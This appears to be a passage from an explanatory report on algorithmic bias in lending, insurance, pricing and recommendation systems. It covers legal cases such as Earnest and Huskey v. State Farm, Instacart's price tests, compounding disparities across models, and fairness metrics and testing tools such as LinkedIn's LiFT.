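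The attorney general also objected to decisions that people made at Earnest. Until 2018, its underwriters could override the model, and some applicants in similar financial positions got different results. Earnest later designed a model for new student loans to reproduce at least some of the earlier refinancing decisions. Under a separate rule, Earnest rejected anyone without at least a green card before considering whether the person could repay. Earnest's policy required staff to certify that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending rules, but its compliance officer never received a certificate. The attorney general alleged that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact.

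Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its lending models every year and keep an inventory of the models, their data and their test results. Events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee may trigger further tests. The case is evidence of what a regulator expects a lender to check, but because the parties settled, no court decided whether the disparity existed. The attorney general's announcement refers to artificial intelligence, but the disputed default rate was in a formula that people had written by hand.

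### Extra checks on insurance claims

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners in Illinois, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, allege that the insurer's software sends Black customers' claims for closer checks more often than white customers'. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) cites as evidence a 2021 YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

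| Reported experience | White policyholders | Black policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| State Farm paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| State Farm asked for extra documents | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The survey compared protected groups directly. The disparate impact ratio is 0.77 for prompt payment and 0.67 for avoiding a request for extra documents. The plaintiffs put the probability that chance alone would produce the document gap at less than 1%. For the number of contacts, they put it at less than 10%, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard. The figures depend on customers' memories and are not adjusted for the kind or size of claim, which could explain some of the gap.

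Wynn's own experience comes closer to a controlled comparison. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering off her house and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbour, also a State Farm customer, filed claims for similar damage on the same day. Wynn alleges that her claim took about three months longer and that State Farm asked her for documents and inspections it did not require of her neighbour. But this is one pair of claims, and State Farm has not accepted her account.

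The weakest part of the case is the link to a model. The plaintiffs allege that predictions of fraud determine how much scrutiny an insurance claim gets, but they do so "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the plaintiffs' claims but let the main one proceed. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between the company's policy and the disparities. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations could support a case, not whether they are true.

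According to court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence wrote five months later that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the parties to identify the tools before examining their effects. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to make it hand over more material. The parties were still gathering evidence in February 2026, and the court had not ruled on whether State Farm discriminated.

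State Farm has said it treats all customers fairly and pays what it owes promptly, according to Courthouse News. Whatever the outcome, the magistrate's order points to a practical problem for any large firm that has no list of the tools that sort its customers. The firm can't test those tools, and it may struggle to defend itself against a claim about a tool it does not use.

Chatbots are easier to test because an outsider can send the same billing complaint under different names, or in different dialects or languages, and record how often the chatbot offers a refund or passes the customer to a person. Replies may vary between attempts, so each version needs many repetitions. Suppose the chatbot offers a refund in 30 of 100 attempts under one name and 24 of 100 under another. The ratio is 0.8, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With 300 and 240 refunds in 1,000 attempts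 each, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation. Testers would still have to judge which differences count as worse help, since a reply in simpler words might suit one customer and seem patronising to another.

### Instacart's price tests

An investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery service, shows why it matters to separate differences between individuals from differences between groups. In September 2025 the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union asked volunteers to fill the same Instacart basket at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests at Safeway and Target stores. The researchers could use data from 193 of the 437 people who sent in prices.

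About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest. Basket totals varied by about 7%. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same groceries cost $114.34 for some shoppers and $123.93 for others.

The researchers also compared shoppers by age, race, sex and income, and found only small differences that were not statistically meaningful. Individuals saw different prices, but the study found no evidence that prices differed between protected groups. It was not well suited to detecting a modest gap between groups because it averaged only 39 usable shoppers per store. The researchers could not run the full regression analysis on all the shoppers because they had not collected shopping histories in the Safeway tests. The volunteers were also comfortable with technology and did not represent the American population.

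Instacart replied that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. If so, there should be no disparity between groups, and the results are consistent with that account. Groundwork Collaborative notes that Instacart could have used age, sex and household income in its experiments, but that is not evidence that it did.

Random assignment would also weaken the study's estimate of a $1,200 annual cost swing for a family of four. The researchers calculated this as 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart estimates such a family spends on groceries each year. A family would lose that much only if it kept getting the high prices. If assignment changed at random between tests, high and low prices would tend to cancel out over the year.

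Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, about two weeks after the study appeared, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts through the service, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use behavioural data when setting discounts. This means it stopped the tests it described as random but kept a practice that can depend on who the customer is. Instacart's $60 million settlement with the Federal Trade Commission the same month concerned delivery charges and subscriptions, not these tests.

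### The dispute over personal data in pricing

The argument soon spread beyond groceries. In December 2025 Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill to stop companies from using personal data to set individual prices, and in January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for details of its pricing. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that each had 45 days from receiving its order to describe the data and tools it used. The commission is studying whether prices for the same product vary between people because of personal data or other factors, such as loyalty-scheme membership. It has not found that any of the nine broke the law. The inquiry also complicates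 DoorDash's plan to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, which observers told Law360 would attract close scrutiny.

Personalised pricing can make customers pay more, as its critics tend to assume, but it can also make a product affordable to people who would otherwise go without. Suppose a streaming service costs $5 a month per customer to supply. A hundred richer customers would pay up to $20 and a hundred poorer ones up to $10. If the company must charge everyone the same, it makes a monthly profit of $1,500 at $20 and $1,000 at $10, so it charges $20 and the poorer customers go without. If it can charge the poorer customers $9, they get the service, the richer customers pay no more than before, and the company makes another $400.

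The result depends on the mix of customers. With 300 poorer customers instead of 100, a single price of $10 would earn the most, and everyone would already have the service. Personalised pricing would then mainly let the company raise the richer customers' price to $20. Some people might still consider that fair, but the poorer customers would be no better off unless the company also lowered their price.

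The argument also depends on people with less money getting lower prices. At Staples they often paid more, and any model that sets prices by what customers will accept may likewise treat a lack of alternatives as willingness to pay. A firm can check whether its own model charges poorer customers less or more by comparing income groups on average price and the share of customers who buy.

AT&T's $55 plan shows that a single price does not guarantee equal treatment either. In its defence, the company cited its discounts for people on low incomes, a form of pricing by personal circumstances, but customers had to apply for them. A study cited by The Markup found that only about a third of eligible households in 30 large cities had signed up for the federal subsidy. An automatic discount might reach more low-income households, but the company would need a way to identify them.

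Some legislators have tried to stop harmful uses of personal data without banning discounts. Groundwork Collaborative describes a federal bill that would exempt loyalty schemes and broad discounts, and a California bill that legislators narrowed to cover only grocery shops that use personal information to raise prices. But it can be hard to tell a higher price from a smaller discount, because a firm that sets both the selling price and the "original" price can make the same selling price look like a better or worse deal. At one Safeway, every shopper in the Instacart study could buy the same ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

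### What the public record leaves out

No one has publicly shown that a trained machine-learning model caused a gap between protected groups in any of these cases. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this for the hospital model because they had its inputs and scores. Investigators who see only prices or delivery maps can measure a disparity but usually have to guess at its cause. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that such models are harmless.

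In several of the cases, companies treated customers partly according to a place or institution they shared with other people. Amazon used ZIP codes, the broadband companies used where they had built their networks, and Earnest used applicants' colleges. Inputs like these are easy to recognise in a list of features, so they are a sensible place for a firm to start looking, even if a closer study shows that some of them are justified.

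Documented disparities also tend to involve decisions that customers can see and compare. Anyone can look up a broadband offer by address, and a married couple can compare credit limits. A customer who never receives a retention discount, or who waits longer on the telephone because of a low customer-value score, probably does not know that others were treated differently. Customers who do notice a disparity may not be the worst affected. The people who first complained about the Apple Card, for example, generally had good access to credit and were surprised not to get better terms.

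Cases involving famous companies or large gaps are also more likely to be publicised, and some publicised cases are false alarms. A firm with 300 models can't use a handful of scandals to estimate how many of its own have a problem, because it doesn't know how many similar models elsewhere caused no harm or caused harm that nobody noticed. To estimate that, it would have to test a random selection of its own models, including those that have never drawn a complaint.

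## What a very large customer base changes

A firm that had tested a random selection of its models would still have to decide which problems to deal with first. Dodwell and colleagues treat the number of customers as a reason for urgency. Suppose a firm has 40 million customers in group A and 10 million in group B, and offers a discount to 30% of group A and 27% of group B. The disparate impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule, but 300,000 fewer people in group B get the discount than would at group A's rate.

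That figure assumes the firm would pay for more offers. If it had to share out the existing 14.7 million equally, both groups would have a rate of 29.4%, and 240,000 offers would move from group A to group B.

A local company with 5,000 customers and the same percentages would leave out 30 people in group B. Its ratio is also 0.90, so both companies pass the four-fifths rule. However, the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows smaller gaps to count when they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms". With 50 million customers, chance is rarely a plausible explanation for a gap of any size, so the practical test matters more. The text covers hiring, not discounts, and it may be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to do so went to the White House for review.

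### Whether small losses add up

If the discount is worth $5 a month for a year, group B loses $18 million in total, but each person who misses out loses only $60. Someone could reasonably think that wrongly refusing one family a mortgage is worse than denying 300,000 people a small discount. If so, the number of customers affected is a poor guide to what a firm should fix first.

Still, a loss that is trivial for most people can be serious for a few. If one in a hundred of those who miss the discount falls behind on another bill as a result, the large firm has caused trouble for 3,000 households and the local company probably for none.

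Ten thousand local companies with the same rates would together leave out 300,000 people, as the large firm does, so size alone doesn't increase the total harm to society. But one decision at the large firm affects all of those people, so one correction can help them all. A $50,000 study would cost the large firm a tenth of a cent per customer, compared with $10 per customer for a local company. The large firm therefore has less excuse for not checking for bias, even if each person's loss is small.

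### A few hundredths of a percentage point

Small differences in price can add up to a large total, as they do in US mortgages. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examined loans backed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. These bodies cover most of the loss if a borrower defaults, so lenders should have little reason to vary rates by default risk. Yet Hispanic and Black borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with large minority populations. The paper estimates the cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

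Small differences in mortgage rates can add up to a total this large. According to slides on an earlier version of the research (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), minority borrowers pay an extra $160 million a year for each basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) added to their rates. By that measure, $450 million is equivalent to roughly 2.8 basis points across all their mortgages, or $70 a year on a $250,000 loan. The gap on the loans that Bartlett and colleagues studied would be larger, because those loans are only some of the mortgages.

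Many lenders contributed to the $450 million. One with 5% of the market would account for about $22 million if its prices were typical. The four-fifths rule would not help that lender find the problem, because it compares the share of each group that gets a loan, not the interest rates they pay. If the lender approved everyone, the ratio would be 1.0 even if one group paid higher rates.

Economists disagree about whether the higher rates mean that minority borrowers pay more overall. A borrower can pay "points", an upfront fee, in return for a lower rate, so someone with a higher rate may have paid less at the start. Bhutta and Hizmo (2019), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, therefore collected data on rates, points and fees. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reports that Federal Reserve economists found that Black and Hispanic borrowers had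 rates 2 to 3 basis points higher than white borrowers but paid fewer points, which offset the difference. This would be a good defence for lenders if they offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, but a weaker one if they offered minority borrowers worse combinations.

A study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, found larger gaps. Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about six basis points more than white borrowers on conventional purchase loans, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*. Refinancing also cost Black borrowers roughly $1,900 more and Hispanic borrowers roughly $550 more.

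An even larger gap develops after the loan begins. *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy* reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers pay over 50 basis points more than white borrowers in a large sample of loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This is mainly because white borrowers are more likely to refinance or move when rates fall. Much of the gap would remain even if everyone started with the same rate. A bank that checked only its pricing model would miss this gap, even though its marketing models may influence who hears about refinancing.

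### Several models in a row

A large firm may also use several models to make one decision. For example, the firm with 50 million customers might first screen out people with poor payment records, then select those likely to leave, and finally those whom a discount is likely to persuade to stay.

| Customers remaining | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this step | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
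| At the start | 40 million | 10 million | | |
| After the payment model | 24 million (60%) | 5.4 million (54%) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After the churn model | 12 million (50%) | 2.43 million (45%) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| After the persuasion model | 6 million (50%) | 1.09 million (45%) | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each model passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole fails it. The process selects 15% of group A and about 10.9% of group B, so group B receives about 406,000 fewer offers than it would at group A's rate. To keep the combined ratio at 0.80 or above, each step would need a ratio of about 0.93 in a process with three equal steps, or about 0.96 in one with five.

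These ratios multiply only because each one describes the customers who reached that step. Testing every model on the full customer base may give misleading results, as an example in *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) helps to show. Everyone in one group has a 75% chance of approval. In the other group, half have a 100% chance and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If a customer needs approval from two such models that decide independently, the chance of getting both is 56.25% in the first group and 62.5% in the second, a ratio of 0.90.

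A team that tested both models on everybody would find a ratio of 1.0 for each. If it tested the second model only on customers who had passed the first, it would find approval rates of 75% and 83.3%, because the first model had removed many of the second group's weaker candidates. A team could also overestimate unfairness by assuming that disparities compound. If three models each have a ratio of 0.90 but reject exactly the same people, the combined ratio is still 0.90. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that separate tests of the parts can't establish whether a system is fair unless the testers also understand how the parts fit together.

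Sometimes a customer needs only one success. Dwork and Ilvento use the example of college admissions, where getting into at least one college matters most. They use a standard called individual fairness, which limits the gap between two people's chances based on how much they differ in relevant ways. Suppose that limit is three percentage points, and one customer has a 30% chance of getting an offer while another has a 27% chance. Over two independent decisions, their chances of getting at least one offer are 51% and 46.7%. That 4.3-point gap exceeds the limit, although each decision on its own stays within it.

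The gap shrinks again with enough offers, since almost everyone gets at least one. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair decision can't break the limit if everyone already has at least an even chance of success and the new decision also gives everyone at least an even chance, which few marketing offers do.

### Campaigns that compete

Models with different purposes can also interfere with each other. Suppose a telephone company sends each customer at most one offer a month, and phone upgrades take priority over retention discounts. The upgrade model selects 20% of group A and 40% of group B, because more people in group B have old phones. The discount model selects 30% of each group, independently of the upgrade model. Only customers who did not get an upgrade offer can receive the discount, so it reaches 24% of group A (0.8 × 0.3) and 18% of group B (0.6 × 0.3). The ratio of these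 rates is 0.75, even though the discount model selects the same share of each group.

The careers advert in Lambrecht and Tucker's study may have reached fewer women for a similar reason, because shops were bidding for the same advertising space. Dwork and Ilvento prove that some models that are fair separately become unfair when they compete, whatever rule decides between them, so changing the rule will not always fix the problem.

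Their remedy is to choose a campaign at random for each customer and run only that campaign's model. If the telephone company gave each campaign an equal chance, the discount would reach 15% of both groups. That is fewer people in each group than before, because a customer assigned to the upgrade campaign can no longer get the discount if the upgrade model rejects them.

If a shop outbids an employer for adverts to new mothers, a simpler remedy is for the employer to bid more for women in general. But the extra bids may reach women without children. The employer's figures for men and women could then match, hiding the fact that mothers still see few of the job adverts.

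### The same customers each time

Suppose the firm with 50 million customers makes ten different decisions, each of which leaves out 10% of them. If the decisions are independent, probably nobody is left out of all ten. If all ten rely on the same customer-value score, the same 5 million people are left out every time. They miss the discount, wait longest on the telephone and get the slowest repairs. The selection rate for each decision is 90% either way, so screening one project at a time would not detect the difference. This overlap is a better reason for concern about small harms than the number of people affected, because many minor losses to one person can add up to a serious one.

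Research suggests that different companies' models often fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise facial expressions, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text, using results from three systems on each of eleven test datasets. On one dataset of spoken digits, the systems' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

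Improving one system did little for cases on which both other systems had failed. These cases made up 27% of the errors that the improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. When Amazon improved its analysis of one set of reviews, it corrected 303 answers, none of them for a review that both of its rivals had got wrong.

Some recordings may be hard for any system, so expecting systems to make errors independently is a demanding standard. Toups and colleagues reply that people had no difficulty labelling the examples the team looked at. Their data cover 2020 to 2022 and count errors on test material rather than refusals of service, so they do not show how often customers lose out repeatedly. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) provides evidence that shared training data is one cause of repeated failures. In tests on standard fairness datasets, it made models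 more likely to fail the same people, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. A firm that builds most of its models from one customer database should expect some of this effect.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people worry too much about many organisations using one algorithm. If two employers have one job each and there are three candidates, one candidate will be left without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking, though sharing one may change who that is.

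Their reply works because a candidate who takes one job stops competing for the other, whereas a telephone customer who gets a discount can still go to the front of the queue and receive a free upgrade. A shared score can therefore concentrate all the benefits on the same people and leave more customers with nothing, even if the firm offers a fixed number of each benefit.

### One model or thousands of employees

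A firm that doesn't use a model usually relies on its staff, who may also be unfair. Suppose 5,000 employees each decide which of a different 10,000 customers get a discount. Each employee favours one of two groups, and the gap between the groups' discount rates varies randomly around zero from employee to employee, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Across the whole firm, these biases would nearly cancel out, typically leaving a gap of less than a tenth of a point. A single model with a bias drawn from the same distribution would typically have a gap of several points, and it would apply to all 50 million customers.

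This advantage disappears if employees share an assumption, such as that older customers never leave, because their biases then add up as a model's would. Employees may also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with models on images of skin conditions and found that the doctors were more likely than the models to be unanimously right or unanimously wrong about an image. Unlike the doctors, the models agreed with each other more often on images of darker skin.

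A shared bias is easier to find in a model than in the decisions of individual employees. Hedden and Raghavan point out that when one ranking determines the outcome, an investigator can trace discrimination to it. Goldman Sachs, for instance, could explain its Apple Card decisions to the regulator. An employee who makes 50 discretionary decisions a year leaves too few records to distinguish bias from chance, and may not remember why they made each decision.

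A model is also easier to correct. Lu, Simester and Zhu (2023), in *Optimizing Scalable Targeted Marketing Policies with Constraints*, show how a firm can build limits on disparities into one rule for choosing promotions. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the expected profit from giving customer *i* promotion *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ, a number from 0 to 1, be how much of that promotion the rule assigns. The rule maximises

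Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

subject to the firm's limits. One limit might be that ZIP codes with many Black households get about as many discounts as other ZIP codes. The researchers used data from a field experiment in which a wholesale club tested six options, including no promotion, on more than 2 million people. Standard methods struggle with so many customers and limits, so a firm might otherwise have to make one decision for each segment and accept a lower profit. The new method makes it practical to choose for each person. It does not tell the firm which disparities to limit, and the law may restrict the use of protected attributes to do so.

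Centralising decisions can have a drawback even when the model is better than any one employee. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of decision-makers can do worse overall by adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each would use alone. Independent judges have different information and make different mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan answer that combining the separate algorithms into one can work at least as well as using them separately, and often better, but are unsure whether this is feasible in practice.

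Evidence is mixed on whether automation narrows racial gaps in lending. Bartlett and colleagues compared "FinTech" lenders, which rely heavily on online applications and automated decisions, with other mortgage lenders. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two had similar racial gaps in interest rates. FinTech lenders had smaller gaps on FHA loans made in 2009–2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018–2019. This suggests automation may help, but the two kinds of lender may also have different customers, and conventional lenders use software too.

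By contrast, Lu and colleagues cite research that found the revenue gap between Black and white Airbnb hosts grew after the company introduced an automated pricing tool. That result may depend on which hosts used the tool as well as on the prices it suggested.

A firm can make this comparison if it measures its employees' decisions before a model replaces them. If staff at the firm with 50 million customers had offered the discount to 30% of group A and 24% of group B, group B would have received 600,000 fewer offers than it would have at group A's rate. A model with rates of 30% and 27% would halve that shortfall. The firm would have good reason to prefer the model, but the improvement would not justify ignoring the 300,000 people who still miss out.

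## The tests a routine screen runs

Selection rates such as 30% and 27% do not show whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another. There are several ways to count mistakes, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four ways to compare groups

In the formulas below, *A* is a customer's group, *S* is the model's score, and *Ŷ* = 1 means the firm selects the customer. *Y* = 1 means the event the model predicts happens, such as a fraud or a cancelled contract.

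The difference in selection rates between groups *a* and *b* is

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) − P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*).

The statistical parity difference subtracts one group's selection rate from another's, while the disparate impact ratio divides them. The choice matters when few people are selected. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 0.5.

Equalized odds requires

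P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*)

for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0. When *y* = 1, each side is a true positive rate, the share of real events that the model catches. When *y* = 0, it is a false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom the firm selects by mistake.

Precision, also called positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of selected customers for whom the event really happens. Equal precision requires

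P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *b*).

Calibration across groups applies the same idea to each score *s*, rather than to everyone above the threshold:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *b*).

The difference in selection rates is a natural starting point for an offer, since even customers chosen by mistake benefit. The true positive rate also matters because it measures the share of intended customers the offer reaches.

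For a fraud check, the most important measure is usually the false positive rate, the share of honest customers who face an investigation. Precision is also worth comparing across groups, since lower precision in one group means the firm is investigating its members on weaker evidence. The firm can calculate precision from the claims it investigates, but to estimate the other rates properly, it needs to investigate a random sample of claims the model did not flag as well.

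Calibration suits a ranking because a ranking depends on every score, not on a single threshold. LinkedIn found a calibration problem in "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends other members' profiles. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among members with the same score, recommendations of women led to new connections more often than recommendations of men. The scores for women were therefore too low, and the feature ranked women below men who were no more relevant.

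### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a share *p* of a group's *N* insurance claims is fraudulent. This share is the group's prevalence. A model with true positive rate TPR catches TPR × *p* × *N* of the frauds. For each fraud it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV honest claims. Dividing the number of honest claims it flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* honest claims in total gives

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

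If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for a model with a precision of 0.9 and a true positive rate of 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds caught | 600 | 1,200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 67 | 133 |
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 1.7% |
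| Selection rate | 6.7% | 13.3% |

An honest customer in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. To bring group B's false positive rate down to group A's, the firm would have to let the groups differ in precision or in the share of frauds caught. It could keep precision at 0.9 in both groups by catching only 27% of group B's frauds, or keep catching 60% of them by raising precision in group B to about 0.95. The conflict disappears only if fraud is equally common in both groups, the model makes no false accusations, or it catches no fraud at all.

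Precision can differ between groups even when scores are calibrated. If the firm flags claims with scores above 0.8, and most of the flagged claims score 0.95 in one group and 0.85 in the other, precision will differ by about ten points. A screen that reports all the measures will therefore often find at least one gap. The firm should decide which measure matters for each kind of decision before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team may choose the one its model passes.

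### LinkedIn's toolkit

The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit, which Vasudevan and Kenthapadi describe in *LiFT* (2020), runs these comparisons on very large datasets. An engineer writes a configuration file that names the data, the protected attribute and the measures. LiFT takes each person's ID, score and actual outcome from the model's results and uses the ID to look up their protected attribute in a separate file. It doesn't need the model's features, so a model with 600 features takes little more work to test than one with 50.

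LiFT then counts correct and incorrect predictions in each group, spreading the work across many computers, and calculates the measures from those counts. It can also check the training data for groups that are rare or have unusual outcomes. According to the instructions LinkedIn (2020) published with the code, the engineer can enter a threshold. Without one, LiFT can count a score of 0.7 as 0.7 of a selection. This method is convenient but could miss a disparity that appears only at certain thresholds, like the one in the telephone company's trial.

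Finally, LiFT checks whether chance could explain a gap. Its permutation test takes a random sample of records, then repeatedly shuffles the group labels among them and recalculates the gap. If very few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi found that about 100,000 records were enough, and that one computer could do the shuffling faster than a network.

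A simple permutation test can mislead when groups differ in ways other than the gap being tested. Suppose a screen compares the average error in predicted spending for 80,000 younger and 20,000 older customers. The true averages are equal, but the older customers' errors have twice the standard deviation. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 18% of the time, because shuffling mixes the two groups and so understates how uncertain the older group's average is. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by dividing the gap by its standard error, both in the real data and again after each shuffle. The standard error measures how much the gap would vary by chance from sample to sample.

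LinkedIn used LiFT in the regular training of three models, testing by gender and country.

| Model | Records | Features | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member safety | 28 million | About 50 | Apparent bias against members of unknown gender in one country |
| Member safety | 3.5 million | About 600 | Different true positive rates by gender |
| Job ranking | 23 million | About 130 | No bias in ranking accuracy |

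To compare computing requirements across datasets, Vasudevan and Kenthapadi ran the same 18 measures on each one. The tests used roughly a tenth of the computing resources needed to score the test data, and ran several orders of magnitude faster than training. Matching people to their protected attributes took about half the time. These figures cover only computing, not the time staff spend interpreting the results.

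The apparent bias in the larger safety model was a false alarm. LinkedIn knew the gender of very few members in that country and had put everyone else in the "unknown" group, so the comparison relied on a small number of men and women. A screen could make this easier to spot by showing each group's size and the share of people with missing data next to every result.

The gap in the other safety model was real, and the formula above explains it. The model had to meet a fixed, high standard of precision, and prevalence differed by gender. False positive rates were extremely low for everyone, so the difference appeared in the true positive rates. LinkedIn accepted the gap because human reviewers handled the cases the model missed. A firm where nobody checked those cases might reasonably reject it.

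The job-ranking result does not rule out bias against women, because the test compared the area under the curve (AUC) for each group. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen relevant result above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. If a model subtracted 0.2 from every woman's score, the AUC among women would not change, but women would tend to rank lower in lists that also included men. Vasudevan and Kenthapadi acknowledge several other definitions of a fair ranking.

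### What LinkedIn has changed since 2020

The public version of LiFT gained a method for adjusting rankings, but LinkedIn last updated the code in May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms. The company's published work since then has mostly been about which measures to use and how to protect the data.

By 2023 LinkedIn had a default fairness measure for each side of a recommendation. LinkedIn requires calibration for the people it recommends, who compete for a limited number of places, and a minimum quality of service in every group for the people who see the recommendations. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that engineers should not have to choose a definition of fairness for each product, because they can't be expected to know enough about its social setting. Engineers can run the tests without seeing anyone's demographic data.

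LinkedIn has since added tests by race and ethnicity, using the estimated probability that a person belongs to each group. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report results for two systems. The first ranks members. The researchers compared members in neighbouring positions to check whether the lower-ranked one had turned out to be more relevant, and found no significant sign that the system ranked members of historically marginalised groups too low or too high in the top six positions. The second recommends items to members, and the quality of its recommendations did not differ significantly between six racial and ethnic groups.

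However, all six groups scored below 80% of the average for the full test data. The researchers think this is probably because they could test only some US members. The comparison between groups may still be sound for those members, but it may not apply to everyone who uses the system.

The new system also replaces permutation tests with bootstrap intervals. It draws 1,000 samples from the original records, allowing repeats, and recalculates each group's result for each sample. The middle 95% of a group's results forms its interval, and LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' intervals do not all overlap. For two groups with equally precise results, the intervals separate only when the gap between the results reaches about 2.8 times its standard error, compared with 1.96 in an ordinary test. The rule therefore produces fewer false alarms but misses more real disparities, so overlapping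 intervals are not evidence that two groups are treated equally.

Definitions can also vary. Osoba and colleagues calculate the false positive rate by dividing the number of mistaken selections by the number of people in the group, rather than by the number who should not have been selected. In the insurance example, this would give 0.67% and 1.33% instead of 0.7% and 1.7%. A firm that compares results across teams or years needs to record each measure's formula as well as its name.

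In late 2025, some women publicly complained that their LinkedIn posts reached far more people after they changed their profiles to male, in some cases getting up to 700% more views, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*. Free Malaysia Today's *Women don fake mustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight* (2025) reports LinkedIn's reply that its algorithms do not use gender as a ranking signal. LinkedIn also said that it tests whether the feed systematically ranks one group lower or gives one group worse content, though these tests might not settle the complaint.

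The women's experiments are weak evidence, because the reach of a post varies for many reasons. But a feed could pass a calibration test and still show women's posts to fewer people. If readers respond less often to posts by women, an accurate model will predict fewer responses and rank those posts lower. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that their default can preserve existing inequalities, and they leave those to other changes in the product.

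### Whether a gap is large enough to matter

Suppose a screen samples 80,000 customers from one group and 20,000 from another, and finds selection rates of 30% and 27%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.36 percentage points, so the gap is more than eight standard errors. Chance is an implausible explanation for a gap that large, but the test does not show whether a difference of three percentage points matters.

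An interval is more useful than a result of "significant". Here the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2.3 to 3.7 points, and for the disparate impact ratio from about 0.88 to 0.92. If the firm had decided in advance to review ratios below 0.8, it could be confident that this project's ratio was above that threshold. With groups of 800 and 200 customers and the same rates, the interval for the gap would run from about −4 to 10 points, so the firm could not tell whether the gap was large, small or in the other direction.

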